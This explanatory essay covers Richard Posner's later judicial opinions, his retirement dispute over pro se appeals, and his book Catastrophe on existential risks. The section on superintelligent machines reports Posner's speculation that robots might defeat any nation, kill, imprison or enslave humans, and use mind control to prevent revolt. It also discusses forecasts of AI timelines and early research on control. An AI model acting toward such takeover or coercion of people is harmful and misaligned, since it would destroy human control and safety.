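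In *William Crawford v. Marion County Election Board*, Evans called the law a "not-too-thinly-veiled attempt" to discourage people likely to vote Democratic. Wood (2007) and three other judges wanted the full court to rehear the case, but a majority refused. The Supreme Court then upheld the law six to three. Stevens (2008), one of its more liberal members, wrote the lead opinion.

Posner later changed his mind about voter ID laws. In *Reflections on Judging* (2013), he pleaded guilty to having written the opinion upholding Indiana's law and said that many people now saw such laws as a means of suppressing votes. He explained that the judges "weren't given the information" they needed to balance fraud prevention against voters' rights. In 2014, when the Seventh Circuit declined to rehear a challenge to Wisconsin's law in *Ruthelle Frank v. Scott Walker*, he wrote a 30-page dissent distinguishing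 that law from Indiana's by both its terms and the evidence about its effects.

Posner deserves credit for admitting the mistake, which judges seldom do. His explanation is only partly convincing, though, because Evans had the same information and reached the opposite conclusion. The episode also illustrates a practical problem with judging by consequences. An appeals court has no research staff and mostly depends on what the parties submit. When there is little evidence, a pragmatic judge has to guess, and Posner guessed that fraud was a real problem.

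### Same-sex marriage: *Baskin*

In *Sex and Reason* (1992), Posner found rational grounds for refusing to recognize same-sex marriage and doubted that courts should impose it. He had changed his mind by 2014, when he wrote the opinion in *Baskin v. Bogan* for a unanimous panel that struck down the bans in Indiana and Wisconsin nine days after hearing the arguments.

The states' main defense was that marriage exists to keep a couple together when they conceive a child by accident, which same-sex couples cannot do. Posner judged this defense by its consequences. Indiana let first cousins marry once both were 65, even though they would not be having children. Many same-sex couples were raising adopted children, who would benefit if their parents could marry. The states could not show that the bans made heterosexual couples any more likely to marry. Posner concluded that the bans seriously harmed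 a minority and had no offsetting benefit. When Wisconsin's lawyer appealed to tradition at the hearing, Posner answered that forbidding blacks and whites to marry had been a tradition too.

The Supreme Court left the decision in place and, in 2015, established a right to same-sex marriage nationwide. Posner's admirers can say that he looked at new evidence and changed his view, as a pragmatist should. His critics can say that public opinion had changed between 1992 and 2014 while the Constitution had not. Both descriptions are accurate, and Posner would probably have accepted the critics' as well, since he thought courts had to consider how the public would react to their decisions.

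### Updating a statute: *Hively*

Kimberly Hively taught part-time at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, and said that it had refused her full-time jobs because she was a lesbian. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, but for decades courts had held that the ban did not cover sexual orientation. In *Hively v. Ivy Tech* (2017), the full Seventh Circuit ruled eight to three that it did.

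Chief Judge Diane Wood wrote the majority opinion. Posner wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and gave his own reasoning. ABC News' obituary, *Richard Posner, prolific legal scholar and outspoken appeals court judge* (2026), quotes him on the case without making this clear. Wood argued from the statute that the college had discriminated because of sex, since it would have treated Hively differently if she had been a man with a female partner.

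Posner wanted the court to be more candid. He wrote that the Congress of 1964 would not have accepted this meaning of sex discrimination, and that the judges were giving the statute a new meaning because society had changed. He pointed out that courts had long done the same with the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, which they now interpret using modern economics.

Judge Diane Sykes, who had joined Posner's opinion in the voter identification case, dissented, objecting that amending statutes is Congress's job. Critics make the same complaint about pragmatism in general, and Posner made it easy to press here by conceding the historical point in his concurrence. Hively's side did not need Posner's theory to win. The Supreme Court reached the same result in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where Justice Neil Gorsuch based the decision on the words of the statute, much as Wood had.

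### Pro se litigants and retirement

Late in his career, Posner became more interested in pro se litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. They bring more than half of the appeals in the Seventh Circuit, and many of them are prisoners. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), one such prisoner complained that officials gave him his acid reflux medicine at the wrong times of day. Posner looked up the drug on medical websites and ruled that the case could go on. Judge David Hamilton objected that appeals judges should not do their own factual research. Posner thought it was unrealistic to expect a prisoner to hire a medical expert.

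Posner announced his retirement just before the Labor Day weekend of 2017, effective 2 September. He was 78 and had planned to stay until 80. Most federal judges his age take senior status, which lets them keep hearing some cases, but Posner left the court completely. He told David Lat, the founder of a legal news site, that the court was not treating appellants who represented themselves fairly and that none of the other judges agreed with him, according to Above the Law's *The Backstory Behind Judge Richard Posner's Retirement* (2017). When Lat asked whether he could do more for them by staying, Posner answered that he had "zero support" on the court.

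The dispute was mainly about staff attorneys, lawyers who work for the court as a whole, usually for two years. They review most pro se appeals, which are filed by people without lawyers, and write memos recommending a decision to the judges, who seldom hear oral argument in these cases. Posner accused the judges of generally rubber-stamping the recommendations. According to the ABA Journal's *7th Circuit's chief judge disagrees with newly retired Posner*, he said most judges regarded pro se litigants as "kind of trash not worth the time of a federal ..."

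Posner had offered to review every staff attorney's memo before it went to the judges. He said that the program's director approved but that his colleagues turned him down. He also wanted the court to televise its oral arguments, and complained in Above the Law's *Judge Posner, Uncensored* (2017) that Wood had left him off the committee studying the idea. He argued for both changes in a self-published book, *Reforming the Federal Judiciary* (2017), and drew further criticism for printing internal court memos in it.

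Wood replied in Above the Law's *The Seventh Circuit Responds to Judge Richard Posner* (2017) that Posner's claims about his colleagues' attitudes were only assumptions. She said that the judges and staff took great care with pro se filings, and that all eleven remaining judges thought the staff attorneys did excellent work, comparable to that of the judges' own clerks. On television she largely agreed with him and said the court was already working on a plan.

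Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. Most pro se appeals fail, but many would fail under any system, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read them. Wood and Posner were both better placed than outsiders to know their colleagues' attitudes. It is easier to see why the other judges rejected Posner's offer, which would have given one judge with strong, well-known views a role in more than half of the court's appeals before the assigned judges had seen them. Posner had also run the court for seven years without fixing the problem, as he more or less admitted when he said that he "awoke from a slumber of 35 years" (quoted in Pro Bono News, *Pro Bono Programs, Spurred by Posner, Should Grow*, 2017).

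After leaving the court, Posner said he might represent litigants who had no lawyer, and in 2018 he founded a nonprofit, the Posner Center of Justice for Pro Se's, to advise them. The center closed the following year. Alzheimer's disease, which doctors had diagnosed in early 2018, ended his public work.

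## Where does Catastrophe fit among Posner's books on public policy, and what did it say about AI?

Between 1999 and 2010, while still a full-time judge, Posner wrote ten books about public controversies. *An Affair of State* (1999) dealt with the impeachment of President Bill Clinton. Posner thought Clinton had lied under oath and obstructed justice, but was much less definite about whether Congress should have removed him. In *Breaking the Deadlock* (2001) he defended the Supreme Court decision that settled the 2000 presidential election for George W. Bush, mostly because it spared the country a long fight over who was president. In *Public Intellectuals*, published the same year, he criticized academics who comment on subjects outside their field.

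*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (Posner, 2004) came next. One of its subjects was bioterrorism, and Posner's next four books were about terrorism: *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), *Uncertain Shield* (2006), *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) and *Countering Terrorism* (2007). He opposed the centralization of American intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted a domestic intelligence agency separate from the FBI, and argued that civil liberties should shrink somewhat when the danger grows. *A Failure of Capitalism* (2009) and *The Crisis of Capitalist Democracy* (2010) were about the banking crash.

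These ten are about a quarter of his roughly 40 books, counting each title once. Other totals differ because some people count each edition separately, and *Economic Analysis of Law* alone had nine, while some leave out the books he edited or wrote with others, such as those with Landes.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Posner said that Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, in which a plague wipes out nearly everyone, inspired *Catastrophe* (Rosen, 2004, *Risky Business*). By a catastrophic risk he meant a danger whose worst case could end advanced civilization, humanity or life on earth. He distinguished four kinds, according to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), the most thorough review of the book, and picked one main example of each: natural catastrophes (an asteroid strike), scientific accidents (an accident in a particle accelerator), unintended effects of productive activity (abrupt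 global warming) and deliberate attacks (bioterrorism).

The accelerator risk is the least familiar. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island smash gold nuclei together. A few scientists had suggested that a collision might create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert ordinary matter it touched into more of itself, until the whole earth was a dense ball about 100 meters across. Most experts consider this close to impossible.

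Posner put no number on the overall risk of human extinction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that he rated it "significant". Posner thought people neglected such dangers partly because few of them understand science, partly because films make the dangers look like fiction, and partly because earlier predictions of doom had been wrong. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, warned in 1991 that oil fires in the Gulf War could cause crop failures across much of the northern hemisphere. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, noted that Posner was now relying on psychology, which he had dismissed when behavioral economists brought it to Chicago.

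Politicians also have reasons to neglect catastrophic risks. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has only about a 4 percent chance of happening during a four-year term, so an official who ignores it will probably finish the term before it happens. Small countries may also wait for large ones to pay to reduce the risk.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, liked this part of the book. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he used driving to illustrate the problem. Perhaps one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident. That risk seems negligible, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic.

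### The price of an asteroid

Posner compared the dangers by cost-benefit analysis, which requires a price for a human life. He explained the usual method in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, economists divide $70 by the risk to value that person's life at $7 million. But hardly any studies cover much smaller risks, and Posner suspected that people care disproportionately little about them. He therefore cut the figure to $50,000 for the least likely disasters. He multiplied this by 12 billion, double the world's population at the time, to make some allowance for future generations, and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion.

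For many dangers, nobody knows the probability, so Posner worked backwards from what governments spend, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. If a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 billion loss, it is acting as though the yearly chance of the loss were 1 in 100. If the real chance seems much higher, the government is probably spending too little. Parson recognized this as a variant of the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of a loss (P) times its size (L). Posner divided B by L to find P.

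Posner considered an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million, since most of the victims would be poorer than Americans, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. NASA was spending about $3.9 million a year to catalog near-earth asteroids, a figure that Stone cites from the book. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 769 million a year. For the actual probability, Posner used a British government task force's estimate of 1 in 250,000. The expected loss was therefore $12 billion a year, about 3,000 times what NASA was spending.

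*What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on a talk Posner gave in Washington in 2005, garbles the example. It has the same $3 quadrillion loss and the same 1 in 769 million, but puts the real probability at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. The expected loss would then be only $30 million to $60 million a year, which would still justify spending more than $3.9 million but makes a far weaker case. Parson's account shows that those longer odds are for a much bigger asteroid, about 10 kilometers wide, which would kill everyone. For that asteroid Posner used the $600 trillion figure, so the expected loss was $6 million to $12 million a year, and Parson thought the existing spending might be about right.

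In Posner's figures, an asteroid that kills all of humanity costs $600 trillion, while one that kills a quarter of it costs five times as much. This is because Posner lowers the value of a life from $2 million to $50,000 once the risk drops below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for the cut "remotely persuasive". At $2 million a life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, and the expected loss from the larger asteroid would be $240 million to $480 million a year. The mistake therefore made Posner's case for asteroid defense look weaker than it was.

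### How far the method can go

The Brookhaven accelerator shows the method at its worst. Posner put the cost of building and running it for ten years at $1.7 billion in present value, and made what he called a wild guess that its benefits would be worth $2.1 billion. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that it would destroy the earth. This added about $500 million to the cost, which then exceeded the benefits by $100 million. Parson repeated the calculation using European physicists' upper limit of 1 in 500 million. The expected cost of extinction fell to about $10 million, and the accelerator passed easily. Anyone can get the answer they want by changing one of these inputs, and the calculation does not help to choose their values.

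Posner's climate change estimate contains a simple arithmetic error. He divided $1.7 billion of yearly American spending by a loss of about $67 trillion and got an implied probability of 1 in 388,000, but the correct answer is about 1 in 39,000. After correcting this error and some of the assumptions, Parson got roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the range of expert estimates. On that basis, the United States might already have been spending about the right amount.

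Ronald Bailey, who wrote the report in Reason, thought Posner left out much of what society already does to protect itself. Posner considered a bioterrorist attack that would kill 100 million Americans, at a cost of $1 quadrillion. He counted only the $2 billion a year of federal spending on biodefense, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Bailey would also have counted intelligence work, military action against terrorists and much ordinary medical research. He guessed that this would put the implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which would mean spending of at least $100 billion a year. Bailey had a point that Posner's accounting was narrow, but only part of an army's or a drug company's budget helps stop a plague.

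Parson's more basic criticism was that a ratio of total spending to total loss does not show what the next dollar would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster. Posner's 2008 chapter addresses this problem without naming any critics. Suppose, he wrote, that the $2 billion for biodefense cuts the chance of the great attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is still $100 billion a year, but there may be nothing further worth buying. He concluded that the ratio is "just a clue". This answer is sensible but concedes a lot, because the method can then suggest only where to look for underspending.

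Reviewers disagreed mainly over how much that matters. Graham Allison, a Harvard expert on nuclear terrorism, complained in the *Washington Post* of "heroic but arbitrary assumptions", as quoted in Complete Review's *Catastrophe*. The philosopher Peter Singer was more impressed. In his *New York Times* review, excerpted in Isegoria's *Apocalypse When?* (2005), he accepted that even an extremely improbable event can have a significant expected cost if it is bad enough. He found the book repetitive and questioned the relevance of its two pages on punishing computer hackers, but warned that we ignore its message "at (a small risk of) our (very great) peril."

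Singer and Parson were right to separate Posner's warning from his calculations. One does not need to put a dollar value on humanity to see that $3.9 million a year was very little to spend on looking for asteroids.

### The remedies and the libertarian objection

Posner proposed a center to assess catastrophic risks, a science court, an international environmental protection agency, a bioweapons agency, a tax on carbon emissions and limits on advanced scientific study by foreigners in the United States. Quirk (2006) called the list "a scattergun approach". On terrorism, Posner was willing to consider much wider surveillance and even punishing terrorists' families. He did not apply his cost-benefit framework to these measures, and Parson doubted that anyone could, since they involve a choice between liberty and security that has no obvious monetary value.

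Libertarians noticed that nearly every remedy Posner proposed made government bigger. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006) argued that governments had caused many of the dangers themselves and had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. It also argued that private firms would have had little reason to build the Brookhaven accelerator, which belonged to the US Department of Energy, so ending the subsidy would end the risk.

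Posner eventually came close to this view on the accelerator. In the 2008 chapter, he doubted that taxpayers should pay to satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early universe, and thought that even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling argument against continuing to pay. He also preferred a carbon tax to research subsidies, partly because a tax would let companies decide which technologies to develop.

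The objection is weaker for dangers that no government created. The reviewer hoped that private donors would pay for asteroid defense, but donations for such projects are usually expected to fall short because everyone benefits whether or not they give. In a footnote, the reviewer conceded that it would probably be wrong to let a private owner expose the whole earth to even a 1 in 100 billion chance of destruction, a limit that someone would have to enforce.

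### Superintelligent machines

Posner gave AI much less space than his four main examples. Stone reports that Posner compared intelligent robots to genetically modified salmon, which might escape and outcompete the wild kind. An IBM computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and Posner observed that chess is modeled on war. He thought that robots "several generations from now" might be able to defeat any nation. Mises Daily quotes him as saying that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". He imagined them using mind control to prevent a revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*.

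According to Parson, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. He thought the obstacle was software, since hardware as powerful as the human brain would be easier to build. None of the remedies that reviewers describe was specific to AI. Stone connected the danger to Posner's plans for a science court and for lawyers with more scientific training, but Posner intended both for scientific risks in general, and neither would help much against a machine that could win a war.

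The investor and blogger Peter (2005), in a review also titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that the book gave AI so little attention, and guessed that Posner saw AI as an engineering problem that better laws would not solve. That explanation seems doubtful, because deflecting an asteroid is an engineering problem too. Stone thought Posner overestimated the difficulty of the software, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers that could reason by 2030 or 2040.

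Recent forecasts are closer to Moravec's, or earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, such machines will appear about 23 years after *Catastrophe*, so "decades" was a good estimate, though a weaker reason for setting the subject aside.

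Posner's own argument about climate change helps explain why. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that warming will do $1 trillion of damage in 20 years, and that in ten years we will know whether it is coming. Preventing it then would cost $500 billion. Discounted at 3 percent a year, and allowing for the 30 percent chance that we never have to pay, that is an expected cost of about $260 billion today. Now suppose that spending $100 billion at once, on better technology, would halve the later bill. The expected cost of waiting falls by $130 billion, so the early spending is worthwhile even though the danger is distant and may never arrive. (Posner discounted incorrectly and got slightly different figures, but the conclusion is the same.)

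The same logic could have supported early research on controlling superintelligent machines, if that research would make the later problem cheaper to solve, but Posner did not apply it to them. His 2008 chapter leaves out AI, although Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote a chapter about it for the same volume.

Posner had already written about thinking machines in 2000, when he reviewed *Rattling the Cage* for the *Yale Law Journal*. In the book, the lawyer Steven Wise argued that courts should recognize legal rights for chimpanzees because of their mental abilities. Posner objected that this theory would also give a sufficiently capable computer a claim to rights. The objection will persuade only readers who already find rights for computers absurd.

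He was also unenthusiastic about people merging with the technology. The economist David Friedman had suggested that scientific progress might turn people into "more or less immortal near-gods". Posner answered in *Catastrophe* that this could count as a form of extinction, since we say that early hominids died out, not that they became us.

### Writing outside his field

In *Public Intellectuals*, Posner argued that specialists can spot mistakes in an academic's scholarly work, but the public soon forgets the mistakes academics make when commenting on the news. He especially criticized failed predictions of disaster, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famines in the 1970s. Three years later he published *Catastrophe*, his own book about possible disasters, which covered astronomy, physics, climate science, biology and computing. In it he admitted that he was not a scientist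 and had no authority to settle scientific disputes.

His complaint fits *Catastrophe* in part. Parson thought the summaries of the science read as if research assistants had prepared them, and the tenfold error on climate is the sort of mistake a specialist referee should catch. But Posner supplied 706 footnotes, by Complete Review's count, and took most of his probabilities from scientists. Specialists did check the work in academic journals, and Fischhoff was fairly warm about it, although Posner was an outsider to Fischhoff's field. The weakest numbers in the book, the $50,000 value placed on a life and the guessed benefits of the accelerator, came from the economics, where Posner was supposed to be the expert.

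The complaint fits the books on the financial crisis better. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, reviewed *A Failure of Capitalism* in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009 and judged Posner's grasp of economic ideas shaky. Posner had spent 40 years on price theory, which explains how people and firms respond to incentives, but banking panics and depressions belong to macroeconomics. Later that year, Posner wrote in the *New Republic* that until the crash he had never thought to read John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, the book that founded macroeconomics.
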